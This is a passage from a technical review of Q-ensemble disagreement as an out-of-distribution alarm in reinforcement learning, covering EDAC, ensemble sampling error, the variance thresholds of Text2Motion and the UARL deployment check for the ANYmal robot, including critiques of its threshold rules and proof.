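$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q_k(s,a+hw)\big] \approx h^2\, w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\nabla_a Q_k(s,a)\big]\,w,$$

where $\nabla_a Q_k$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes in every direction. If the gradients point nearly the same way, there is at least one direction in which the agent can leave the data without the critics disagreeing. Adding critics helps only because a few of them may happen to slope differently.

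The remedy, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), directly penalizes similarity between each pair of critics' gradients on recorded actions during training, with weight $\eta$. The critics can still agree on the value of those actions. EDAC averaged 85.2, slightly above SAC-N, with ten critics for the half-cheetah and walker and 50 for the hopper. On a hopper dataset recorded from a mediocre policy, 50 critics scored 7.3 without the penalty and 101.6 with $\eta = 1$.

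But the weight needs tuning. On the same dataset, the score fell to 75.5 at $\eta = 5$, and on recordings of random hopping, even $\eta = 1$ reduced the score from 25.3 to 6.7. Fifty critics also weren't excessive for the hopper. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* used ten critics throughout when comparing EDAC with other methods, and EDAC scored 58.1 on a mixture of mediocre and expert hopping. An and colleagues had reached 110.7 on the same mixture with 50 critics.

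An and colleagues also tried rewarding the critics just for disagreeing on recorded actions. The table gives the results on expert recordings of the walker.

| Method | Standard deviation, recorded actions | Standard deviation, random actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement, weight 100 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 20 |
| Rewarding disagreement, weight 200 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5,236 |

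The critics with the largest spread on random actions were not the most useful, because their spread on recorded actions was nearly as large. EDAC's spread was almost nine times larger on random actions than on recorded ones. An alarm likewise needs the spread to be much larger on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

### The spread is itself an estimate

Even with independent targets and varied gradients, the measured spread partly depends on chance. Another set of random starting weights would produce different members and a different standard deviation in the same state. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, prove for infinitely wide, independently trained Q-networks that the variance measured from $K$ members, with $K-1$ as the divisor, is distributed as

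$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K-1}\,\chi^2_{K-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the true variance over all possible starting weights. The chi-squared variable $\chi^2_{K-1}$ has mean $K-1$ and variance $2(K-1)$, so the measured variance has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Taking the square root roughly halves a relative error. The standard deviation is therefore off by about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is 35% for five members and 24% for ten. The same formula holds for any independent, normally distributed estimates.

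With a hard threshold, this error often determines whether the alarm goes off in close cases. If the true standard deviation in a state is 0.8 and the threshold is 1, a five-member ensemble will set off the alarm 18% of the time. When the highway truck's ten-member ensemble rejected the lane change in front of the speeding car, the coefficient of variation was just over 0.005 above the threshold. A 24% error on 0.025 is 0.006, so an ensemble with different starting weights could have allowed the lane change.

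Setting the threshold at a percentile of normal data still gives the intended false-alarm rate, because the normal data contain the same random error. However, the error makes the alarm miss some unfamiliar states. In the following calculation, the true standard deviation is 1 in every familiar state and 2 in every unfamiliar one, so perfect measurements would always distinguish the two.

| Members | Relative error of the standard deviation | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Miss rate |
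|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 1.54 | 33% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.37 | 10% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.16 | under 0.1% |

The ensemble members don't change after training, so if they happen to agree about an unfamiliar state, they will agree every time they evaluate it. Taking more measurements while the agent stays in that state won't help detect the shift.

### What large ensembles cost, and cheaper substitutes

Large ensembles of small networks are practical on a modern graphics card, which can run the members in parallel. An and colleagues measured 21.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps for SAC with two critics and 44.1 seconds with 500, while memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 GB. EDAC with 50 critics took 30.8 seconds and 1.8 GB. Ghasemipour and colleagues, using an older card, found that 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. In another set of tasks, because they had limited computing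 power, they used networks about a sixtieth the size of their competitors', which they partly blamed for a poor result on a simulated running humanoid. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the number of critics as a drawback of SAC-N.

Ensemble members can share weights to save computation. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three such designs: several heads on one network, one network with several inputs and outputs, and BatchEnsemble, in which each member rescales a shared set of weights. With 64 members, the multi-head design ran at 88% of the speed of a single network. BatchEnsemble worked best of the three on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker tasks, but all three failed in the mazes with most settings.

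The Rank-One MIMO Q network also builds its members by rescaling shared weights. Each member $k$ multiplies the shared matrix $W$, entry by entry, by a matrix made from two vectors:

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^{\top}).$$

This design needs 70,656 weights for a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, whereas ten separate members need 655,360. It averaged 83.6 on 15 datasets and trained almost six times faster than PBRL, an earlier ensemble method that averaged 74.4. But these datasets came from the same three robots on which BatchEnsemble had done fairly well, so the result doesn't show that the design would work in the mazes. The design also trains all its members towards a shared minimum.

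Evidence on BatchEnsemble from outside reinforcement learning is mixed. It matched full ensembles in one of the comparisons described earlier, but *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that its members disagreed little and that it detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as a single network.

Other methods estimate the spread without training an ensemble. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) trains one model to estimate what the variance of an ensemble would be. Zanger and colleagues use a fixed random network $g$ and invent a reward for which $g$ is exactly the right Q-function:

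$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. A second network $u$ learns Q-values from this reward. It can recover $g$ where the recordings cover everything the policy will go on to do. Elsewhere a gap remains, and $(u-g)^2$ measures the uncertainty. For infinitely wide networks, half of this squared gap equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble. Sampling error remains, since an estimate from $M$ heads is as noisy as one from $M+1$ separate members, but an extra head takes much less compute than an extra network.

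They tested the method in a gridworld with four coloured doors. The recordings came from a skilled agent that consistently failed at some doors, such as those on the north wall. Before each task, the new agent could reject some door colours and was then assigned one of the remaining colours. The table shows its average return in the largest grid.

| How the agent chose which doors to reject | Return |
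|---|---|
| At random | 3.39 |
| Newness of the starting state and first action | 2.25 |
| Ensemble spread, 3 members | 4.64 |
| Ensemble spread, 15 members | 6.09 |
| Ensemble spread, 35 members | 6.53 |
| Single-model substitute | 6.72 |

Most of the improvement came between three and 15 members, where the relative sampling error falls from 50% to 19%. Newness did worse than random choice because the recordings included almost every combination of task and grid. Problems arose later in the path, where the agent would have to depart from what the recorded agent did. Q-value spread at the start could reflect these later problems.

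*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes an ensemble from one trained network. The method randomly changes a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that the outputs on familiar data stay nearly the same. The members agree near the familiar data and may disagree elsewhere, although Quint notes that some unfamiliar inputs produce no extra disagreement. Quint tested the method on image recognition and on predicting how simulated robots move, not on Q-values. For a Q-network, it would have the same weakness as a shared target, because every member would inherit whatever errors the original network had learned from its targets.

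Designers still use shared targets when they want better training rather than an alarm. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the critics' standard deviation from their minimum and trains every critic on the result. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this improved two standard algorithms by an average of 18.5% and 18.8% on six simulated robots. With two critics, the minimum is the mean minus one standard deviation, so the new target is the mean minus $1+\alpha$ standard deviations. A standard deviation computed from two critics is also noisy, with a relative error of roughly 70%.

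### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The offline results are good evidence that spread rises for unfamiliar actions in familiar states. An and colleagues compared recorded actions with random ones in states taken from the dataset. A distribution shift after training usually brings new states, in which every action is unfamiliar. The agents' high scores don't show how spread behaves in new states, because the agents were tested on the same simulated robots that had produced the recordings. None of these studies set an alarm threshold or measured false alarms and misses.

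A spread that works well as a penalty may also be unsuitable for an alarm. Suppose that in two familiar states, the standard deviation is 1 for every action in the first and 5 for every action in the second. The penalty lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change. But an alarm applies the same threshold to both states, and a threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm for every action in the second.

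Ghasemipour and colleagues ran one small test with unfamiliar states. An agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right-hand end. They recorded random movements, deleted every transition that touched the stretch from −0.33 to 0.33, and trained 64 networks to evaluate a policy that always moves right by 0.1. With independent targets, the spread was small to the right of the gap and grew from right to left across it. The spread was also large in all the recorded states to the left of the gap, because the policy would have to cross the gap from there.

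Whether those responses count as false alarms depends on what the alarm is for. Under UBOOD's definition, they are false alarms because the states were in the training data. For someone who wants to stop a robot before it gets into trouble, they are early warnings. A designer who only wants to know how new the current state is would do better to measure that directly.

The spread in this test also depended on how the networks' weights were scaled. In a follow-up with networks up to 32,768 units wide, the useful pattern disappeared as width increased under the scaling that the infinite-width theory assumes. It survived under another scaling, which lets very wide networks learn new features from the data. Narrow data cause a different problem. When the recordings contain only expert behaviour, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need an extra penalty on all actions outside the data,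 as in CQL. They believe that ensemble members can't predict how bad a poor action is if the data contain no poor actions.

A shift can also change what an action does without changing what the agent observes. If a robot's motor weakens but its sensor readings stay the same, the members receive the same inputs, so their spread can't change until the robot reaches a new state. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) contrast offline penalties, which teach an agent to avoid unfamiliar actions, with their own aim of detecting an unfamiliar environment before deployment.

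## A robot task planner: a threshold set with deliberately invalid actions

Some newer robot systems use a language model to suggest actions, some of which make no sense. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) used the variance of a Q-ensemble to discard such suggestions before the robot moved. The researchers knew in advance what a nonsensical suggestion looks like, so they generated many of them to set the variance threshold.

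### From an instruction to a plan

The robot is an arm at a table with several boxes, a rack and a hook. Its four skills are pick, place, pull and push. A language model takes an instruction, such as to put two boxes on the rack, works out the goal and proposes a sequence of skills. For each skill, a trained policy supplies the details of the movement, such as where to grip the object.

Each use of a skill is a whole episode, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the Q-value is the probability that the skill will succeed. For each skill, Lin and colleagues trained eight Q-networks to classify 800,000 simulated attempts as successes or failures. The networks were trained on observed outcomes instead of estimates of later values, so the problem of shared targets in offline learning did not arise.

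To judge a whole plan, the planner predicts the state after each skill and multiplies the Q-values:

$$p(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{H} Q(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the number of skills in the plan. Six skills with Q-values of 0.95 give a plan with a 74% chance of success. The planner adjusts the movements to make this product as large as possible, trying 10,000 candidates in each of ten rounds. For example, it can choose a grip on the hook that will make a later pull easier.

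The language model sometimes proposed picking up the table, or placing an object that the robot wasn't holding. The training data included failed attempts to pick up boxes but no attempts to pick up tables. Some of these invalid skills received high Q-values, so the planner selected them, and attempting them caused control errors or other failures. The search makes such mistakes more likely, because a single overestimate among 100,000 candidates can make an invalid skill look feasible.

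### One threshold for each skill

The planner rejects a state-action pair if the variance of the eight Q-values reaches a threshold $\epsilon^{\psi}$ specific to the skill $\psi$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big] \ge \epsilon^{\psi}.$$

To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues generated 100,000 invalid state-action pairs for each skill. This took less than an hour on one processor because invalid actions always fail, so they didn't need to be simulated. The variances on these pairs were about ten times larger than those on the training data, whatever the mean Q-value. They chose thresholds low enough to flag invalid pairs reliably but high enough not to flag familiar ones. They don't report the resulting miss and false-alarm rates.

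| Skill | Variance threshold | Equivalent standard deviation | Highest mean Q-value the check can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Place | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Pull | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Push | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

The last column follows from the fact that success probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If their mean is $\bar Q$, their variance can be at most $\bar Q(1-\bar Q)$. Suppose seven members give picking up the table a probability of 1 and the eighth gives it 0. The mean is 0.875 and the variance is 0.109, so the planner rejects the action. If the eighth member gives it 0.3 instead, the mean rises to 0.91, the variance falls to 0.054, and the action passes. (Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing the variance raises the limits in the table slightly.)

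The check therefore can't reject the actions with the highest mean Q-values, which are the ones the planner prefers. The miss rate could also be higher in use than on the calibration data. If Lin and colleagues sampled the invalid actions at random, as they did the training actions, most of them probably had lower Q-values than the actions the planner's search would find. Measuring the spread of the log-odds, which have no upper limit, would avoid the ceiling, but it would magnify harmless disagreements, such as one between Q-values of 0.99 and 0.999.

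### What happens after a rejection

Text2Motion first uses the language model to generate five complete plans. It keeps those that should reach the goal, discards any that contain a rejected skill, and chooses the one with the highest probability of success. If no plan is left, the language model generates five possible next skills, and Text2Motion discards the rejected ones. It multiplies each remaining skill's Q-value by the language model's rating of the skill's usefulness, then adds the skill with the highest score to the plan. The language model then generates complete plans again, starting from the predicted new state.

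A false alarm therefore usually does little harm, since the planner can take another suggestion while the robot waits. At worst, the planner finds no plan. The simulated truck, by contrast, had to brake when its ensemble rejected every action, and braking has its own risks.

Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of its test runs, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models. But every planner in the comparison used the same variance check, so the difference doesn't show how much the check helped. Lin and colleagues didn't test the planner without the check. They used language models from the GPT-3 generation, and current ones would probably propose picking up a table much less often.

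*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) contains the closest test of such a check. This Stanford thesis retells the Text2Motion work and also covers STAP, the component that Text2Motion uses to choose movements. In one experiment, the robot had to pack objects onto a rack, but some were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, which had never happened in training. Discarding the plans with the most uncertain Q-values greatly improved the success rate. In a second task, reaching for objects with a hook, the planner succeeded 97% of the time without this filter and slightly less often with it.

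The filter in these experiments used SCOD, a method that estimates the uncertainty of a single network after training, instead of an ensemble. It always discarded a fixed number of plans rather than applying a threshold. In a familiar scene, this throws away good plans, which may explain the small loss in the hook task. Agia notes that an ensemble would make planning faster than SCOD does, but would require changes to how the skills are trained.

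### Why the designers could make their own examples

Text2Motion works in a closed world, where the planner knows every relevant object and its position. It describes a scene with three relations: one object is on another, under another, or in the robot's hand. Lin and colleagues listed every valid arrangement of the objects to produce the training data, and used the same knowledge to identify invalid actions. Nobody could similarly list everything unusual that a car might meet on the road.

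However, a designer who can list the invalid actions can also forbid them directly. A rule against picking up the table and a rule against placing anything the robot isn't holding would catch both examples above every time. An ensemble is useful mainly for problems that such rules don't cover, such as a tipped-over box or a predicted state that has drifted from the training data. The calibration examples didn't represent these problems.

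Deliberately invalid actions can't determine the best threshold for detecting subtler shifts. Suppose every familiar state-action pair has a Q-value variance below 0.02 and every invalid one has a variance above 0.15. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly. But if picking up a tipped-over box has a variance of 0.06, a threshold of 0.03 would catch it and a threshold of 0.10 would miss it. When the groups are this far apart, it is safer to set the threshold just above the familiar values and use the invalid examples only to check it. This causes more false alarms in familiar situations that the calibration data left out.

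The designer could instead add the invalid pairs to the training data as failures. The Q-networks would then learn to give them low values, which would fix the original problem for those actions. But the networks' estimates for those pairs would also converge, so the designer would need other examples to set the threshold. The networks might also learn little about other kinds of invalid action.

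### Whether artificial outliers can stand in for real ones

Most of the evidence on this question comes from image recognition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra category for everything else. The only training examples in that category were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans there because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

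Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong signal for detecting OOD inputs, because it shrinks everywhere as familiar data accumulates. In their test, a network with a Bayesian final layer got worse at detection as its training data grew. But in Text2Motion, the ensemble's predictions still differed clearly on invalid actions after training on 800,000 examples per skill. The problem therefore doesn't always appear at that scale, at least for inputs as unusual as these.

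The choice of artificial outliers can greatly affect how well a detector works. *RODEO* (2025) compares detectors trained with different kinds. On handwritten digits, detectors scored 60.1 out of 100 when trained with random noise, 90.0 with ordinary photographs, and 99.4 with outliers adapted to the familiar data. On CT scans of the head, the scores were 59.0, 61.8 and 87.3. Adapted outliers did best on most of the datasets, but photographs did slightly better on images of industrial products.

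*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained on street images with artificial objects from 90 categories edited into them. Only 20 of those categories appeared in the test images, and the detector also found objects from categories it had never seen. It did worse when the artificial objects were less varied, but a quarter of the edited images was enough for most of the benefit. For Text2Motion, this suggests that many kinds of invalid action would be more useful than many examples of the same kind.

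In all these studies, the outliers trained the detector. Text2Motion used them only to choose one number per skill, which leaves much less room for overfitting. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted detectors of increasing complexity to unfamiliar images, then tested each one on other images from a dataset used in fitting and on a dataset left out. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for classifiers trained on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

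| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The most flexible detector in the table did very well when tested on the dataset used to fit it. On a new dataset, it lost most of its advantage in the ImageNet tests, and in the CIFAR-100 tests it did worse than a detector with no fitting. It had largely learned to recognise the dataset it was fitted on. The gap in performance between the two datasets was much larger when the detector could tell which familiar category an image resembled. The number of parameters mattered less, since increasing it from 13 to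 about 540,000 with the same 13 measurements widened the gap by only 1.6 percentage points.

Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the dataset that the benchmark sets aside for tuning, and its performance carried over to the other datasets without any loss. Other work also suggests that detectors with few parameters are safer to tune. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters from their signals, reports that the detector with the most parameters sometimes failed badly, probably because it had overfitted to the kind of outlier used for tuning. Mondal and colleagues found that random noise and slightly altered familiar images were good substitutes for real outliers only in some settings, but that all the tuning methods they compared gave similar results for detectors with few parameters. *Catalyst* (2026) still uses noise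 for tuning, choosing one of its detector's settings by testing the detector on noisy copies of familiar images.

These results are only partly reassuring for Text2Motion. The constant in Lee and Kang's study sets how a detector combines two measurements, whereas Text2Motion's constants are alarm thresholds. A good AUROC on a new dataset doesn't guarantee a low miss rate at a fixed threshold, as the earlier results for the image detector ODIN showed.

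The thresholds of 0.06 to 0.12 could similarly catch nearly all requests to pick up a table but miss many tipped-over boxes. Lin and colleagues' simulator could supply examples of both, along with objects of new shapes and sizes. A designer could set the threshold using some of these types of example and measure the miss rate on the others, as Lee and Kang did with whole datasets.

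## A walking robot: critics trained to disagree and a check before deployment

Lin and colleagues used their invalid actions only to choose a threshold. Uncertainty-Aware RL (UARL), which Danesh and colleagues introduced in their paper on safe domain randomization, uses artificial examples to train the critics. The critics learn to disagree about data from altered simulations. Their disagreement about recordings from a real robot then determines whether a new policy may run on that robot.

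### How much to vary a simulation

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. No simulation matches the real robot exactly, so they often use domain randomization, which draws physical properties such as body mass or ground friction at random from a range for each training episode. If the range includes the real values, the policy should work on the real robot.

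Nobody knows the right range in advance, and a wrong one can be dangerous. Danesh and colleagues explain that a policy trained for too heavy a payload may hold the body too high and tip over, one trained for too light a payload may crouch and strain the joints, and one trained on ground with too much grip may slip. All three appear to walk well in simulation. Engineers normally find such faults by trying the policy on the hardware, a risk that UARL tries to remove.

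### The loss that drives critics off their targets

UARL trains on two sets of data. The nominal data $\mathcal{D}$ comes from simulations within the current range, and the repulsive data $\mathcal{D}'$ comes from simulations just outside it. Each critic $Q_i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)\right], \qquad y_i = r+\gamma\, Q_i(s',a').$$

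The first term is the usual squared error between the estimate and its target $y_i$. The exponential term equals 1 when a critic matches its target on the altered data and falls towards zero as the two move apart, so training favours a poor fit on that data. The constant $\delta$ sets how large the gap must be for the term to become small. At the chosen value of 0.01, a gap of 0.01 reduces the term to 0.61 and a gap of 0.03 reduces it to 0.01. The researchers adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during training to keep the exponential part at about 10% of the total loss.

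The idea comes from DENN (Wabartha, Durand and colleagues, 2020), an ensemble method that requires its members to differ from a fixed reference network at chosen inputs. UARL uses each critic's own target in place of the reference network.

A gap of 0.03 is small if returns are in the hundreds, but it can build up because the target contains the critic's own next estimate. With a discount of 0.99, a critic that exceeds its target by 0.03 at every step of a long altered run ends up 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3 points too high. Another critic that falls short by 0.03 at every step ends up 3 points too low, so the standard deviation of their two estimates is 3.

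However, the loss pushes each critic away from its own target, not from the other critics, so two critics that are both 3 points too high agree perfectly. EDAC, by contrast, compares the critics' gradients in pairs. If each critic were equally likely to move up or down in some region, two critics would move in the same direction half the time. UARL used only two critics, while the EDAC agents in the same experiments had ten.

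Two critics also give a very noisy measure of spread. In the earlier calculation, where the true standard deviation doubled in unfamiliar states, two critics would miss 67% of those states and five would miss 33%. For two critics to miss only 5%, the standard deviation in unfamiliar states would have to be about 31 times that in familiar ones. Training the critics to disagree might produce a difference that large, but ordinary random starting weights probably wouldn't.

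The critics receive the state and action but not the mass or friction. If the same state and action appear in both datasets, the two parts of the loss conflict, because one favours a good fit and the other a poor one. The critics can learn to disagree only where the altered physics leads to recognisable states, for example when a heavy load makes the body sag.

### Widening the range until the variance falls

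The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Record an existing policy in the unaltered simulation, which gives the nominal data, and in one where a single parameter varies slightly, which gives the repulsive data.
2. Train a new policy and its critics on both.
3. Compute the critics' variance on recordings from the target setting, such as the real robot.
4. If the variance is above the threshold $\tau$, widen the range and record the current policy there. These recordings become the repulsive data, and the old repulsive data joins the nominal data. Retrain and return to step 3.
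5. Deploy the policy once the variance is below $\tau$.

Each time the randomization range widens, the critics have to agree on conditions where they had just learned to disagree. Their variance on the target recordings should therefore fall once the range includes the target's conditions. If it never falls, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping to re-examine the randomization or the recordings.

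UARL, which starts training on a narrow parameter range and then widens it, usually needed fewer samples than ordinary agents trained on the final, widest range from the start. This was true in 84% of 45 combinations of robot, algorithm and varied parameter, although the saving was statistically significant in only 35%.

The target recordings are not used to train the policy, but someone still has to collect them, and they come from a different policy. If that old policy walks slowly and never slips, the critics may disagree little on its recordings even though a faster new policy would slip on the same floor. The check covers only states in the old policy's recordings, and the new policy may take the robot into others.

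### The Ant with five and ten times its mass

The main detection test uses the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent first trained at the robot's normal mass, and the researchers then widened the range of masses to five times that mass and then to ten. At each stage, they counted masses the agent had trained on as in-distribution and all others as OOD, and plotted the critics' variance over 100 rollouts.

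UARL was added to AWAC, an offline algorithm that imitates the more successful recorded actions, and compared with plain AWAC and four ensemble methods. PBRL and RORL penalise unfamiliar actions in training, while EDAC and DARL are designed to improve uncertainty estimates. With UARL, familiar rollouts stayed below the threshold and altered ones above it at all three stages. PBRL and RORL did not separate the two groups. DARL separated them well only at the first stage, with normal mass. EDAC separated them strongly after the mass range reached five times normal, but rarely after it reached ten times.

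EDAC's result shows how little its earlier success with unfamiliar actions in familiar states guarantees. A heavier body changes where each action leads.

The comparison favours UARL, though. Even at the first stage, its repulsive data came from bodies five times heavier than normal, so its critics had already been trained on the kind of change used in the test. That advantage is fair if a designer can guess which property will change. But the tests always varied the same property as the training did, so they don't show how critics trained on heavy bodies would respond to a weak motor. The results are also plots of variance, without miss rates, false-alarm rates or AUROCs.

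Danesh and colleagues report similar separation for the half-cheetah, the walker and a simulated swimmer when they varied mass, friction or the randomness of the starting position. The changes differed greatly in size. The half-cheetah's mass rose by only 5% of its normal value at each stage, so UARL seems able to detect shifts less extreme than the Ant's. The researchers also trained UARL on the hopper, for which SAC-N had needed hundreds of critics, but they don't include it in the detection results.

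In simulation, they could also run the Ant's policy regardless of the check. They did this in the target simulation after each of three training phases, first measuring the variance on the target recordings. Returns rose as the variance fell, with both AWAC and CQL. This is the paper's best evidence that the check predicts performance. But each phase also brought the training range closer to the target, so the number of phases completed might have predicted the returns equally well. A stronger test would compare policies with the same amount of training but different variances.

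### ANYmal-D

ANYmal-D is a four-legged robot with 12 motor-driven joints. The researchers trained its policy on 4,096 simulated copies at once, using a two-critic version of PPO instead of an offline algorithm. Adding the disagreement term barely changed the simulated robot's returns.

The researchers first recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. They then trained a policy in simulation, varying the mass added to the robot's body between −1 and 1 kg. It walked stably there, but the critics' variance on the ten recordings exceeded the threshold, so the policy failed the check. They widened the range to between −3 and 3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps. The variance on all the recordings was then below a recomputed threshold, and the policy passed. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way.

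The approved policy then controlled the real robot in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and smooth resin-coated terrazzo, and with a 3 kg payload. The robot followed its commands in every trial without falling, overheating or overloading its motors. Danesh and colleagues don't give the number of trials, and even ten without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The paper describes the refusal as correct because it flagged hidden risks, but doesn't report running the refused policy on the robot. That policy might have walked just as well as the approved one. The trials therefore include one approval that turned out well and provide no information about false refusals. Running the refused policy with the robot hanging from a safety line would have tested this directly.

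Other work suggests that 3 kg is a modest load for this kind of robot. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) describes hardware tests in which an ANYmal walked reliably under policies from two training approaches, in some tests with a 13 kg payload. The 3 kg payload is also exactly at the edge of the approved range, so the trial tested a condition that was included in the policy's training.

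It is also unclear what the check detected. If the robot carried no payload in the ten recordings, its true added mass was 0 kg, which the mass range included from the start. The high variance would then have come from another difference between simulation and reality, such as the motors. Widening the mass range could still have helped by exposing the policy to more varied movement, but the approved range would be weak evidence of the robot's real mass.

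The critics' design raises another doubt, because the training target on ANYmal used the lower of the two critics' estimates. If the disagreement term also used this shared target, small gaps between the critics would not build up. In the earlier example, with one critic 0.03 above its target and the other 0.03 below, the standard deviation would stay at 0.03 instead of growing to 3.

### Four readings of one threshold

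The paper describes the threshold in several incompatible ways. The main text sets it at the 5th percentile of the variances in 100 normal rollouts and treats anything higher as OOD, which, taken literally, would flag 95 of the 100. The captions mention a 95% confidence interval, and the appendix refers to a "95% envelope" of normal variance. The table shows what share of normal rollouts each reading would flag.

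| Reading of the rule | Normal rollouts above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 95% |
| Upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average of 100 rollouts | about 42%, if the variances are normally distributed |
| 95th percentile | 5% |
| Upper end of the range that contains the middle 95% | 2.5% |

A threshold that flagged 95% or 42% of normal rollouts would contradict the plots, which show UARL's familiar rollouts below the threshold line. "5th percentile" is therefore probably a mistake for "95th percentile" or "upper 5%". The version that Danesh and colleagues posted in July 2025 doesn't clarify which was meant.

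The appendix also recommends a formula for practical use:

$$\tau = \sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + z_{1-\alpha}\frac{\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$ is the variance on normal data, $N$ is the number of critics, $\alpha$ is the desired false-alarm rate and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the matching point of the normal distribution (1.64 for 5%). This formula adds a variance to a standard deviation, which have different units, so the result depends on the scale of the rewards. With two critics and a normal variance of 1, the threshold is 2.16. If every reward is ten times larger, the normal variance is 100 and the threshold is 111.6, only 1.12 times the normal level. For independent, normally distributed estimates, the false-alarm rate would rise from 14% to 29%, and neither figure is close to the intended 5%.

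How the check combines the recordings matters as much as the percentile. The written procedure compares a single variance with the threshold, but on ANYmal the researchers checked whether all ten recordings were below it. Suppose 5% of normal rollouts exceed the threshold and the recordings are independent. The chance that ten normal recordings all pass is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, so requiring all ten to pass would reject a familiar robot 40% of the time. Averaging avoids this but can hide short dangerous episodes. If the variance is 20 in 2% of steps and 1 in the rest, the average is only 1.38, although a robot can fall in far less than 2% of a run.

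Recomputing the threshold after each widening can let a policy pass even though the critics disagree as much as before. Suppose the variance on the target recordings is 4 and the threshold is 3, so the policy fails the check. If the wider range raises the normal variance and moves the threshold to 5, the same recordings will pass with their variance still at 4. The new threshold is still a sensible test of whether the robot resembles the wider simulation, but a designer should report both the variance and the threshold at each stage to show whether the critics have become more certain. Danesh and colleagues also require good performance in simulation, which gives some protection against a range so wide that the policy learns nothing well.

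### From different physics to disagreeing critics

The theoretical argument for UARL begins with the true Q-values in two environments. Let $\phi$ be the physical parameters in training and $\phi_t$ those of the target. The paper's main proposition states that

$$\lVert Q_{\phi_t}-Q_{\phi}\rVert_\infty \ge \frac{\gamma\,(L_R+L_T\lVert Q_{\phi_t}\rVert_{\text{Lip}})}{1+\gamma}\,\lVert \phi_t-\phi\rVert.$$

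The left side is the largest difference between the two sets of Q-values over all states and actions. On the right, $L_R$, $L_T$ and $\lVert Q_{\phi_t}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}$ are limits on how steeply the rewards, the outcomes of actions and the Q-values can change. If the inequality were true, any change in the physics would change some Q-value by at least a proportional amount.

The proof contains an error. Let $G$ be the gap on the left and $B$ the largest change that the new physics makes to the training targets. The proof correctly implies that $(1+\gamma)G \ge B$. By a lemma in the paper's appendix, $B$ is *at most* $C = \gamma(L_R+L_T\lVert Q_{\phi_t}\rVert_{\text{Lip}})\lVert\phi_t-\phi\rVert$, but the proof uses it as *at least* $C$. If $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 5, the proof does not rule out a smaller gap than the proposition requires. A robot carrying a small flag whose stiffness affects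 neither the robot's movement nor its reward is a counterexample, because changing the stiffness changes the physics but none of the Q-values.

A large change in body mass will normally alter the true Q-values anyway. The bigger problem is that the proposition concerns true values, whereas the check measures disagreement between estimates. The paper connects the two with an identity. If $Q_t$ is the true value in the target setting, then for $K$ critics with mean $\bar Q$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

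$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Q_k-Q_t)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar Q-Q_t)^2.$$

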